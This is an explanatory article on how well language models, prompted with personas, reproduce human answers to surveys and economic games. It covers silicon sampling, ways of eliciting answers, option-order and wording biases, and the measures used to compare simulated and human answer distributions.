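# How well language models simulate human answers to surveys and economic games

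## What is a simulated survey respondent?

A simulated survey respondent is a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) prompted to answer a survey or play an economic game as a described person would. The description, called the persona, can be anything from a few demographic facts to the transcript of a two-hour interview. A silicon sample is a set of simulated respondents built to match the make-up of a human population. A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's earlier answers or interview, so that researchers can compare its answers with that person's.

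Simulated respondents appeal to researchers mostly because they cost less than human ones. Gligorić's *Valid Survey Response Simulations* puts the price of a four-week survey at $20,000, while the study that introduced silicon samples spent $29 on one of its simulations. Morris noted in *Your Polls on ChatGPT* (2025) that, by mid-2025, some startups were reaching high valuations by offering AI models as replacements for human respondents. Whether such models answer as people do depends a good deal on how that similarity is defined.

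### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next one. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), the paper that named silicon samples, illustrates this with the words "Can you come". A model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one, and replacing "come" with "eat" reverses the two. A program then draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A persona is text placed before the question, so it makes some answers more probable and others less.

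The draw has a setting, temperature, that controls how random it is. The software divides every score by the temperature before it converts scores to probabilities. For scores z and temperature T, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If a model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% at temperature 1, the split becomes 84 to 16 at 0.5 and 60 to 40 at 2, and close to 0 the answer is almost always "yes". Lowering the temperature widens the split the model already has and raising it narrows it, but it can do little when the model is nearly certain. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose one option with a 70% chance and another with a 30% chance, and got the same option in all 200 calls. On some of their tasks the top two scores differed by more than 14,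 which means odds of over a million to one. Bringing a gap of 14 back to 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17, and the interface allows at most 2.

Instead of sampling an answer, researchers can also read the model's probability for each possible answer, which gives one persona's whole spread of answers in a single call. Newer models increasingly don't allow this. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, temperature and token probabilities are unavailable when a GPT-6 model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason. A request that sets the temperature can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). With models like these, researchers usually have to ask the same question many times and count the answers to get one persona's spread.

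How much training the model has had also matters. A base model has had only pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, base models are poor at answering questions without further training, so researchers give them a document to finish, such as half of an interview. Developers train a post-trained model further on examples of the behaviour they want, and often on human feedback, where people rank alternative outputs and the training makes the higher-ranked kind more likely. The chat assistants most people know are post-trained. They are an odd starting point for reproducing a population's disagreements, because their training rewards the answer that raters like best.

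*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compared model and human answers to questions from the World Values Survey. The standard deviation of answers from Llama 3.1 70B, a base model from Meta, was 1.22 times that of the human answers. After the first stage of post-training, it was 0.59 times the human figure, and the share of exact matches with human answers had risen by less than one percentage point. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulations of human behaviour, reports that base models came closer to the human answers on questions that divide people than on questions where people agree, while post-trained models came closer on questions where people agree.

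### Survey questions and human reference data

Most questions in this field are fixed-option questions, where the respondent picks an answer from a given list. In a well-known 1986 example, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked Canadians about a hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. Respondents could rate this as very unfair, unfair, acceptable or completely fair, and about 82% chose one of the two unfair options.

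Some survey questions have ordered options. A Likert item, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, typically offers five or seven steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers often combine the answers to several such items into one score for an attitude or trait, and call the set of items an attitudinal scale. A feeling thermometer asks respondents to rate how coldly or warmly they feel towards a politician or a group, from 0 to 100. The options in a vote choice question have no order, so a simulated vote is either right or wrong, whereas a simulated answer of "unfair" is close to correct if the person chose "very unfair".

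Studies often compare simulated answers with human answers from four surveys. The General Social Survey has asked American adults about their attitudes and behaviour since 1972. The American National Election Studies (ANES) interview Americans around presidential elections. The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries a common set of questions, in waves several years apart. Pew Research Center, a polling and research organisation, runs the American Trends Panel, whose members answer surveys regularly, mostly online.

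Even good human data are estimates. Pew Research Center recruits its panel from a random sample of home addresses, and for one survey of 5,119 members it reported a margin of sampling error of 1.6 percentage points and a cumulative response rate of 3%. Random recruitment also helps keep AI-generated answers out of the human data. Anyone can sign up for an opt-in survey, and Pew describes how one person could use AI accounts to complete hundreds of them a day for the rewards. Real people also decline to answer. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey about AI, combines "don't know" answers given by phone with refusals and blanks. Anyone simulating that survey has to decide whether the model may decline as well.

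### The first silicon samples

Argyle and colleagues, at Brigham Young University, worked with GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. They began from an obvious objection: the people who write on the internet are not a representative public, so the model's average answer need not be the average voter's. Write V for a person's vote and B for the person's background. A model trained on internet text will have the wrong mix of backgrounds, P(B), but it may still have the right link from background to vote, P(V | B). In that case a researcher can take the backgrounds from a representative survey and leave only the link to the model:

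P(V) = Σ P(V | B, from GPT-3) × P(B, from the survey), summed over all backgrounds

Argyle and colleagues called this silicon sampling. Its accuracy is limited by the model's algorithmic fidelity, their term for how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social context in the model mirror those within human groups.

Their main test used the ANES of 2012, 2016 and 2020. For each participant, they wrote a short first-person backstory from up to ten facts: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discussed politics, feelings about the flag, and state of residence (the last two were missing for 2020). The text ended with "In 2016, I voted for", with the year changed for the other elections. They then took the probabilities the model gave to the two main candidates' names, adding together variants such as "Trump" and "Donald",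 and counted anything above 50% for the Republican as a Republican vote.

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share, human respondents | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Average probability of a Republican vote, GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Correlation between human and simulated votes | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Same vote, all respondents | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Same vote, strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
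| Same vote, pure independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

The correlation is tetrachoric, a measure for two yes-or-no variables that assumes each reflects whether an underlying continuous leaning passes a threshold. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the 2020 figures cannot come from memory of that year's results. But the backstories included party and ideology, which nearly determine a strong partisan's vote. Among pure independents, GPT-3's predictions were not much better than chance. Argyle and colleagues replied, fairly, that political scientists also find this group especially hard to predict. Still, the headline correlations depend heavily on the link between party and vote, one of the strongest regularities in American politics.

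They proposed four criteria for algorithmic fidelity:

- **Social science Turing test:** people cannot tell the generated answers from human ones.
- **Backward continuity:** people who see only the answers can infer key parts of the persona.
- **Forward continuity:** the answers follow naturally from the persona and the question in form, tone and content.
- **Pattern correspondence:** ideas, demographics and behaviour relate to one another as they do in human data.

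To test the first two, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 and human respondents list four words describing Democrats or Republicans, and hired 2,873 people to judge the lists. The judges thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's were written by humans. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% by chance. The researchers set no numerical thresholds, but asked for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups.

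Two other early papers extended the idea from surveys to experiments. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, defined a "Turing experiment", in which a model has to reproduce the results of a whole sample of study participants, rather than convincingly imitate one person as in Turing's original test. They replicated three classic findings, but in a fourth study most participants simulated with recent models gave perfectly correct answers to obscure questions such as the melting point of aluminium. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, proposed a *Homo silicus*, to be used much as economists use the rational *Homo economicus*. Researchers would give it preferences and information, put it in a situation, and see what it does. When they asked GPT-4 the snow-shovel question, socialist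 personas objected to the price rise and libertarian ones were more tolerant of it.

### Four kinds of fidelity

The vote study contains a small puzzle. GPT-3 matched individual voters best in 2020, the year in which its overall Republican share was furthest off. There is no contradiction, because a simulation can aim at several different things:

- the topline, meaning the share of the whole sample that chooses each option;
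- the answers of a subgroup, such as women or people over 60;
- the relations between questions, such as whether people who trust the government also favour higher taxes;
- the answers of one particular person.

An invented example shows how these can differ. Eight people, four under 40 and four older, answer yes (Y) or no (N) to a question about a new tax and another about trust in government. Each person happens to give the same answer to both questions. Three simulations answer for the same eight people, listed in the same order.

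| | Tax question, under 40 | Tax question, 40 and over | "Yes" to the tax overall | Same answer to both questions | Matches the person's own tax answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Y Y Y N | Y N N N | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | – |
| Simulation A | Y Y N N | N Y Y N | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Simulation B | N Y Y Y | N N N Y | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Simulation C | Y Y Y Y | N N N N | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

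All three simulations reproduce the topline exactly. Simulation A misses the difference between the age groups. Simulation B reproduces that difference but not the connection between tax and trust, and it matches individuals no better than chance. Simulation C matches individuals best, but it does so by stereotyping. Every younger person says yes and every older person says no, which leaves out the one dissenter in each group. A researcher who looked only at individual accuracy would choose C and then report that age fully determines people's answers.

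A perfect copy of every individual would also get the rest right, but personas made of demographic facts cannot provide one, however good the model, because people who share a description differ. Gligorić gives the example of women in an American dietary survey who were all aged 66 to 70, of similar weight, non-Hispanic white and on no special diet, but whose intake in a day ranged from about 500 to 2,500 calories.

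### What the simulations are for

Piloting a questionnaire is the least demanding use of simulated respondents. A researcher might ask them how often they eat fruit, how many servings they eat a day, or whether they ate any yesterday, and look for wordings that are confusing or push answers to one end. The overall results can be wrong, as long as they are off by about the same amount for every wording. Horton and colleagues consider piloting the most obvious use, and include in it calculating how many participants a study needs. That calculation is easier to get wrong because it depends on how much answers vary. If the simulated answers vary too little, the calculated sample size will be too small.

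Filling in missing answers requires more of a simulation. When respondents skip questions or drop out, a model can predict their missing answers from the ones they gave. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) points out that this requires simulating individuals, not just the group as a whole. If the completed data are meant for further analysis, the simulated answers must also preserve the relations between questions. Filling the gaps the way simulation C does would make the age groups look further apart than they are.

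The most ambitious use is to replace respondents entirely. Gallup has begun research on the technology, according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a stake in the outcome). An opinion poll needs accurate overall results and usually accurate results for subgroups. A social scientist testing a theory also needs accurate relations between answers, or an accurate estimate of an experimental treatment's effect. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe the usual argument for replacement as "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that a model matches people on some questions and then rely on it for related ones. Hullman and colleagues accept this for exploratory work but not for confirming a hypothesis, because a match on one set of questions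 doesn't guarantee a match on another. Some proposals go further and would simulate elites, small minorities or people in the past, for whom there are few or no human answers to check against.

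## How is a fixed-option question put to a language model?

Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the size of the country's military should be reduced a great deal, reduced somewhat, kept about as is, increased somewhat or increased a great deal. A person can tick one of these options, but a language model can only continue a text, so a researcher has to write the question as a prompt and then match the model's continuation to one of the five options. The researcher's choices at either step can change the answer.

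### One question, step by step

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, used a fairly typical prompt. They told the model that it was simulating one respondent and listed the person's age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. The model had to predict the person's answer from this profile alone. They then gave the question and its options, lettered A to E, and ended by asking for one letter and no explanation. If the model replied "D", a small program called a parser looked up the letter and recorded "increased somewhat".

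Parsers, which extract the chosen option from a model's reply, need to be written carefully. Chen and colleagues' parser takes the first standalone capital letter that matches an option, so it can read "The answer is D", but it would record a reply that began "A person with this profile" as an A. On numbered scales, it reads the whole number so that a 10 doesn't become a 1. It marks a reply with no usable option as invalid.

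Some researchers avoid the problem by blocking every token that doesn't belong to a listed option. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, instead let the model answer in its own words without seeing the options, then had another model assign each reply to an option. The second model's agreement with a human expert was 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so this step adds some error.

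### Three ways to get a distribution

A single reply gives only one answer, so researchers need other ways to see how the model divides its answers among the options. They can read the probabilities the model assigns to the option labels, sample many answers, or ask the model to state the distribution.

**Reading the label probabilities** takes a single call to the model. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the software returns the probability of each possible next token. Suppose the letters A to E get 2%, 10%, 40%, 20% and 8%, and words such as "I" or "The" get the other 20%. The researcher ignores those words and divides each letter's probability by 80%, which gives 2.5%, 12.5%, 50%, 25% and 10%. This assumes that the first token shows which answer the model would go on to give. *Survey Response Generation* cites earlier work in which it often didn't, and notes that a model may begin with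 something like "My answer is". Many newer models don't provide token probabilities, so the method can't be used with them. An interface that returns only the 20 most likely tokens can also leave out an unpopular option.

**Sampling** repeated answers works with any model that returns text, but precise estimates take many calls. If the model picks an option half the time, an estimate of that share from 50 draws has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Many silicon samples instead consist of one answer from each of several hundred personas, so most of the spread has to come from differences between the personas.

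Sampling assumes that the model's randomness can stand in for human variation. Survey researchers also treat human answers as partly random. In a 1992 model by the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman, a person's answer is an average of the considerations that happen to come to mind. But *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that this account applies to language models, including a 2024 study by Park, Schoenegger and Zhu in which GPT-3.5 gave the same or almost the same answer every time to several nuanced social science questions.

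**Asking for the distribution** means telling the model to estimate the probability that a person with this profile would choose each option, and to return five numbers that sum to 1. This assumes that a model can describe a spread of opinion that it fails to reproduce when it answers, as Jang and colleagues found with simple 70/30 choices. The method doesn't require access to token probabilities, but the model must be able to keep to the format. It also produces no individual answers, so a researcher can't check whether people who want a bigger military also tend to trust the government.

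### Which way comes closest to human answers

Chen and colleagues compared single answers with stated distributions on 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, using the profiles of about 100 real respondents for each question. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the simulated and human answer distributions. This measure runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1.

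| | General Social Survey, single answers | General Social Survey, stated distributions | World Values Survey, single answers | World Values Survey, stated distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.232 | 0.130 (85% of replies invalid) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |

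Stated distributions were closer to the human answers in every case, usually by a wide margin. This is partly because a model that always gives the most likely answer exaggerates majorities. If 60% of the people who share a profile favour a policy, it will produce 100% support among them, while a stated distribution can show 60%. Asking for distributions did much less to improve predictions of individual answers. On the General Social Survey, the share of people whose answer the model predicted correctly changed by less than three percentage points.

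*Survey Response Generation* made a larger comparison of eight ways to elicit an answer, using ten open-weight models and 32 million simulated answers about politics. Stated distributions did well for subgroups in all four surveys. Forcing the model to pick a listed option worked well for individuals, and label probabilities often did poorly for both. The gap between methods depends on the question. For vote choice in Germany's 2025 election, which had ten options, stated distributions misallocated about 30 percentage points less of the vote than label probabilities did. For the 2016 American election, which had three options, the difference was about three points, too small to distinguish from zero.

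Letting the model reason before answering didn't consistently help. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also found no significant difference between direct answers and step-by-step reasoning in simulations of 100 World Values Survey respondents. However, it left out dedicated reasoning models, and *Survey Response Generation* tested only two, both from the Qwen 3 family. There is therefore little evidence on reasoning models, even though some leading models now always reason before they answer.

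The best method also depends on whether the model has had post-training. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested three base models and their post-trained versions on 59 Pew questions about the economy. For the largest pair, the base model's free-text answers put 27% of responses in the wrong category on average, and the post-trained model's put 43% in the wrong category. When the researchers asked for the distribution of answers instead, the error was 22% for the base model and 19% for the post-trained model. Giving every option an equal share would have produced an error of 27%. A researcher using an ordinary chat model will therefore probably get more accurate totals by asking it how people's answers are distributed than by asking it to answer as a respondent.

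*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) compares two "response contracts", its term for the form of answer a prompt demands, on check-all-that-apply questions. Under one contract, each of 500 personas listed the options that applied. Under the other, the same personas gave every option a probability from 0 to 100. The main analysis covered three surveys and up to five models. In 66 of the 128 combinations of option and model, no simulated respondent ticked the option. Some of these options were common among real people. About 22% of real Americans in one survey had visited an emergency room, but with two of the five models no simulated respondent had.

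When the models gave a probability for each option, none of the 128 options came out at zero. That is nearly guaranteed, since a single persona with a 2% chance of ticking an option lifts it above zero. The fall in error is better evidence for using probabilities. The average error per option fell by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points in all eight comparisons where respondents could tick as many options as they liked. But in a German survey that allowed at most two ticks, two of the three models gave probabilities that added up to more than six ticks per person, and their errors grew by about 10 and 20 points until Doudkin scaled the totals down.

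Doudkin also asked the models directly for the distribution of the population's answers, without personas. The average error was 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 for the ticked lists, and the direct question was more accurate in all nine comparisons. A model can therefore estimate public opinion well without simulating respondents. Doudkin's company has a commercial interest in synthetic panels, and this result runs against that interest.

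### Option order and labels

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, to 43 models. They read the label probabilities and repeated each question with its options in different orders, always lettered from A. They then measured what they call A-bias:

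A-bias = (average probability of choosing "A" over all orders) − 1/k

where k is the number of options. With five options, a model that paid attention only to content would choose "A" 20% of the time on average, because each option gets its turn in first place. A model that chose it half the time would have an A-bias of 0.3. All 43 models had a substantial bias, and it was strongest in the small ones.

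The cause of such biases is less clear. Models may favour the letter "A" itself or its usual position at the top of the list. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found a preference for "A" when they moved it away from the top. By contrast, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports a pull towards later options. In that study, reversing the response scale moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or four-fifths of a step on a five-option question. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes the direction of the bias as disputed but its size as well established.

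The newer models that Chen and colleagues tested are less sensitive to option order, but reversing the options still changed about 10% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's single answers on the General Social Survey and 14% on the World Values Survey. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 11% and 23%. Random variation explains little of this, since asking the identical General Social Survey prompt twice changed only 1% of Sonnet's answers and 3% of Haiku's.

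The method of eliciting an answer also affects how much the answer changes with the question's format. *Survey Response Generation* presented each question with and without option labels, and with the options in original and reversed order. For the larger models, chance-corrected agreement across the four versions was 0.74 when software forced the model to choose one of the options and 0.27 when the researchers read the answer from the first token's probabilities.

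### What shuffling can and can't fix

The standard remedy is to ask the question with its options in many orders and average the results. According to *GYROval*, this is the only workable remedy for models that run on a company's servers and return just text. *QSTN* (2025), a questionnaire tool, can automatically shuffle or reverse the options and replace letters with numbers.

Averaging over option orders cancels the bias, but a near-even split that results may contain no information. If a model ignores the question and picks "A" 80% of the time, the result is 80% support when "yes" is listed first and 20% when "no" is first. The average is 50%, which looks like a divided public. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found something close to this in base models, whose averaged answers were almost evenly spread whatever the question, even on whether the respondent had given birth in the past year,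 to which most people answer no. GPT-4's answers resembled those of the American population most closely, yet on 19 of the 25 questions they were still nearer to an even split than to the census figures. The models were given no persona, so the result doesn't show that a persona would fail to help.

Shuffling also gets expensive. Five options have 120 possible orders, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used only 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. It is cheaper to give each simulated respondent one random order. This balances the effect of order in the overall results, but each individual's answer still depends on the order it was given. For a scale such as the military question, only two of the 120 orders keep the steps in sequence, so *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reversed the scale for half the answers and kept the original order for the rest.

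The order of the options affects human answers too. People tend to favour the first options when they read a list and the last ones when they hear it. If every human respondent got the same order, their answers include that effect, and a simulation that averages over orders will leave it out.

### Wording, typos and agreeing with the question

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change people's answers. People tend to agree with whatever statement they are given (acquiescence), and they may react differently to "forbidden" than to "not allowed". Typos don't usually affect their answers. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether models follow the same pattern. They wrote 2,578 pairs of questions and drew 50 answers to each version from nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. One pair consisted of a neutral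 question about whether the country was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak, and a version that began "Wouldn't you agree".

No model's answers shifted the way people's do across all five kinds of wording and format change tested. All nine models changed their answers significantly in response to typos or scrambled letters. The chat versions of Llama 2 generally reacted less than the base versions to the changes that sway people, particularly leading wording, and more to the typos. A model's success at matching human answer distributions didn't predict whether it would react to wording as people do.

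These models are old, and Tjuatja and colleagues took the expected human reactions from earlier research rather than testing the same question pairs on people. Still, the result is a problem for piloting questionnaires on simulated respondents, which seemed the least demanding way to use them. If the respondents behaved like these models, a pilot could miss a leading question and flag a spelling mistake.

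Later evidence on acquiescence is mixed, but it doesn't suggest that models share the human tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Braun, who asked models 37,975 variants of survey-style questions about legal texts and found that in English they leaned towards "no". In the 2026 paper's own tests, some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". Those questions had correct answers, so the results may not tell us much about attitudes. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) looked at attitudinal scales that include statements worded in both directions, so that someone who agrees with everything contradicts themselves. The simulated respondents' average answer was about half a scale point below the human average, whereas extra agreement would have raised it.

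### The order of facts in the persona

The persona is part of the prompt too, and the order of its facts shouldn't affect the answers. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested this by simulating 200 Americans with GPT-3.5 Turbo and asking them 30 policy questions. They repeated this 100 times, changing only the order of each person's demographic and ideological facts in the prompt. On 13 of the 30 questions, the highest and lowest support across the runs differed by at least 10 percentage points. For one abortion question, support ranged from 21% to 41%.

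The gap between the most extreme of 100 runs overstates the usual variation, since the standard deviation across runs was 1 to 4 points, depending on the question. Shor and colleagues report no runs with a fixed order, so some of the variation may come from the model's ordinary randomness. Chen and colleagues tested a related change and found that rewriting the list of facts as a sentence changed about 9% of the two Claude models' answers on the General Social Survey, compared with 1% to 3% when they repeated the same prompt.

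### Invalid answers, refusals and "don't know"

Invalid replies can remove much of a sample. When Chen and colleagues asked models to state distributions on the World Values Survey, Llama 3.1 8B failed to produce a usable one 85% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 40% of the time. The two larger models never failed. Researchers often drop invalid replies, which overstates the model's accuracy if it fails on the harder cases. On the General Social Survey, Llama 3.1 8B predicted 51% of individual answers correctly if only its valid distributions count, but 22% if invalid ones count as errors.

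Refusals can easily go unrecorded in the same way. Tjuatja and colleagues kept asking each model until it gave a valid answer. They also tried GPT-4 but left it out because it gave so few valid answers, probably due to OpenAI's safeguards. Blocking all tokens except the listed options prevents refusals, but then researchers can't tell when the model would have refused.

"Don't know" is nearly absent from simulated data, largely because researchers leave it out. The questions Chen and colleagues used don't offer it, and Grief-Albert and colleagues dropped refusals from the human data and rescaled the remaining answers to 100%. This simplifies the comparison, but the simulation then represents only people who gave an opinion. Much less is known about how often a model would choose "don't know" if it could. Leaving the option out also changes the other answers. When a survey offers both a middle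 option and "don't know", people without a view split between the two. Without "don't know", more of them choose the middle option, so some of the support for keeping things "about as is" on the military question may come from people with no opinion.

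## How is agreement with human answers measured?

Once a simulated sample has answered a question, researchers need a figure for how close it came to the human answers. They have many to choose from, and these can disagree about the same data. Suppose that people and a model answer a question on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree") like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
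|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 3.15 | 1.19 |
| Model | 0% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0% | 3.20 | 0.60 |
| Even split | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3.00 | 1.41 |

The first two averages are almost equal, but a quarter of the people chose one of the end points and no simulated respondent did. The last row shows what a simulation would produce if it used every option equally often, regardless of the question.

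### Measures for whole distributions

The simplest comparison is between averages. Glass's delta expresses the difference in human standard deviations, which puts questions with different scales on the same footing:

Δ = (model mean − human mean) / human standard deviation

In the example it is 0.05 / 1.19, or 0.04, which is tiny. Even with 1,000 real and 1,000 simulated respondents, the difference would not be significant in a t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages. Researchers who compared only averages would therefore find no problem with this model.

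The ratio of the standard deviations, 0.60 / 1.19 = 0.50, does show the problem, because a ratio below 1 means variance compression. But distributions with different shapes can have the same mean and standard deviation. If half of a population answers 2 and half answers 4, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1. Both are the same if three quarters answer 3, one eighth answer 1, and one eighth answer 5.

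Total variation distance compares the distributions option by option. With hₖ for the share of people who choose option k and mₖ for the model's share,

TV = ½ Σₖ |hₖ − mₖ|

The differences in the example are 10, 10, 30, 5 and 15 points, so the distance is 0.35. This means that 35% of the simulated answers would have to move to another option to match the human distribution. The measure doesn't depend on how far they would have to move.

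Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, aₖ = (hₖ + mₖ) / 2:

JS = ½ Σₖ hₖ log(hₖ / aₖ) + ½ Σₖ mₖ log(mₖ / aₖ)

Comparing people directly with the model in this way would mean dividing by zero at options 1 and 5, and using the average avoids that. The divergence is still very sensitive to options that one side never picks. In the example, options 1 and 5 account for about a third of the total variation distance but 71% of the divergence. Like total variation, the divergence ignores the order of the options.

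Its scale also varies between papers. The example scores 0.18 with base-2 logarithms, where the maximum is 1, and 0.12 with natural logarithms, where the maximum is 0.69. Some researchers report the square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.42 or 0.35 here. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) uses three of these four versions in its tables. Figures from two studies are directly comparable only if they use the same version.

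Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, does take order into account. It adds up the differences between the cumulative shares, where Hₖ and Mₖ are the shares of people and of simulated respondents who choose option k or a lower one:

EMD = Σₖ |Hₖ − Mₖ|, summed over every option but the last

In the example this is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.55, so the simulated answers would have to move by an average of 0.55 of a step to match the human answers. Dividing by the scale's four steps gives 0.14 on a range from 0 to 1. The measure treats all steps as equally large, and it makes no sense for unordered options, such as political parties.

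*RADIUS* (Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) used personas with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer questions from several surveys, and two of its General Social Survey questions show why the distance between answers matters. On spending to solve the problems of big cities, 58% of people gave the most common answer, compared with 98% of the model's responses. On sexual relations between adults of the same sex, the shares were 55% and nearly 100%. Total variation was similar for the two questions, at 0.41 and 0.45, but the earth mover's distance was 0.56 steps for the first and 1.18 for the second. The second distance was larger because about a third of people had chosen the opposite end of the scale, three steps away.

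| | Model | Even split | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass's delta | 0.04 | −0.13 | 0 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | 0.50 | 1.18 | 1 |
| Total variation distance | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (base 2) | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Earth mover's distance, in steps | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 |

By every measure except the difference in means, the model in the five-point example does worse than an even split. *SimBench* builds this comparison into its score:

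S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, even split))

A perfect match scores 100 and an even split scores 0. The example would score −133. The benchmark divides by the average for a whole dataset rather than for each question, because a question on which people are evenly split would make the denominator zero. Ten of the 45 language models it tested scored below 0.

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a comparison of averages can be. It uses an unpublished 2010 survey in which 52 young Koreans said how many packs of instant noodles they would buy under 12 different promotions. Predicting the human average for everyone under each promotion gives no error in the mean, but an earth mover's distance, which compares whole distributions, of 2.67 packs. Ignoring the promotions and reusing the pooled human distribution gives a distance of 0.64. The best of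 ten models scored 1.47, and the model with the most accurate means ranked only fourth on distance. The promotions didn't change people's answers much, which makes the pooled distribution unusually hard to beat, but the reversal in rankings between the two measures doesn't depend on that.

### Winners and groups

The distance between simulated and human answers can be small even when the two groups favor different options. On one question in Łajewska and colleagues' tests, people preferred one statement to another by 53% to 46%, while simulated respondents preferred the second by 54% to 45%. The total variation distance is only 0.08, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence rounds to zero, but a survey run on the simulated respondents would misidentify the more popular statement.

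A model's answers can move closer to the human distribution while its top choice remains wrong, and this happens often. Łajewska and colleagues reproduced a model that other researchers had trained on World Values Survey answers. The training reduced the total variation distance on 82.5% of questions, but on 45.9% of those the model still put the wrong option first, even when any option statistically tied with the human favourite counted as correct. Comparing rankings would catch these errors but miss differences in the size of a majority, since a 51 to 49 split and a 99 to 1 split rank the options identically.

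Another approach is to test whether the two distributions differ by more than chance would explain, usually with a chi-squared test. With thousands of respondents, this test rejects even very close matches. It rejected the match on the 53 to 46 question above, and no set of personas passed it on more than 3% of a survey's questions. The result depends on the size of the sample as well as the size of the error, so a good simulation of a large survey can fail and a poor simulation of a small one can pass.

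These measures show whether a simulation gives the right opinions to the right groups only if researchers compute them for each group and then compare the groups. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) did this for several hundred demographic groups in the World Values Survey. Their accuracy score is 1 minus the earth mover's distance on the 0-to-1 scale, averaged over the groups. For their structure score, they measured how far apart the answers of every pair of groups were, both among people and in the simulation, and computed the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. Over 164 combinations of model, question and way of eliciting answers, the median accuracy was 0.83 and the median structure score was 0.06. The models came reasonably close to each group's answers but got almost nothing right about which groups differ. An accuracy of 0.83 is less impressive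 than it sounds, because on the same scale the model in the five-point example gets 0.86 and the even split gets 0.94.

### Measures for matched people

With digital twins, researchers can compare answers person by person. Exact agreement is the share of answers that are identical. For ordered answers, where a near miss should earn some credit, many studies use

accuracy = 1 − MAD / range

where MAD is the mean absolute deviation between the person's answer and the model's, and the range is the highest possible answer minus the lowest. If the person answers 5 and the model 4 on a five-point scale, the accuracy is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

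Both measures depend on which person gets which simulated answer. The table shows what happens with the distributions from the five-point example.

| Predictions | Exact agreement | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, all options equally likely | 20% | 0.63 | 0 |
| The model's answers, dealt out at random | 27.5% | 0.74 | 0 |
| "3" for everyone | 30% | 0.76 | undefined |
| The model's answers, matched as closely as possible | 65% | 0.86 | 0.59 |

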